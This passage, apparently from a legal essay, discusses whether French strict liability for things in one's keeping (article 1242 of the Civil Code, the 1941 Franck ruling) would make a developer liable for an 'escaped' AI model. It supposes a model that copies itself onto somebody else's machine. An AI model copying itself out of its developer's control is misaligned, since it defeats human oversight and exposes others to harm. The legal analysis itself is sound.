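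Businesses therefore have to rely on the law of each member state, which the Directive leaves in place. French law is the most generous to them. Under article 1242 of the Civil Code, a person who has a thing in their keeping is liable for the damage it does, without proof of fault and whether or not the thing is dangerous. An escaped model would fit this rule better than *Rylands* if French judges accept that software is a "thing", which scholars dispute. They would also have to decide who had the model in their keeping. In *Franck* (1941), France's highest civil court held that the owner of a stolen car was not liable for an accident the thief caused, because he no longer had the use, direction and control of it. A developer whose model had copied itself to somebody else's machine would argue that it had lost control in the same way.
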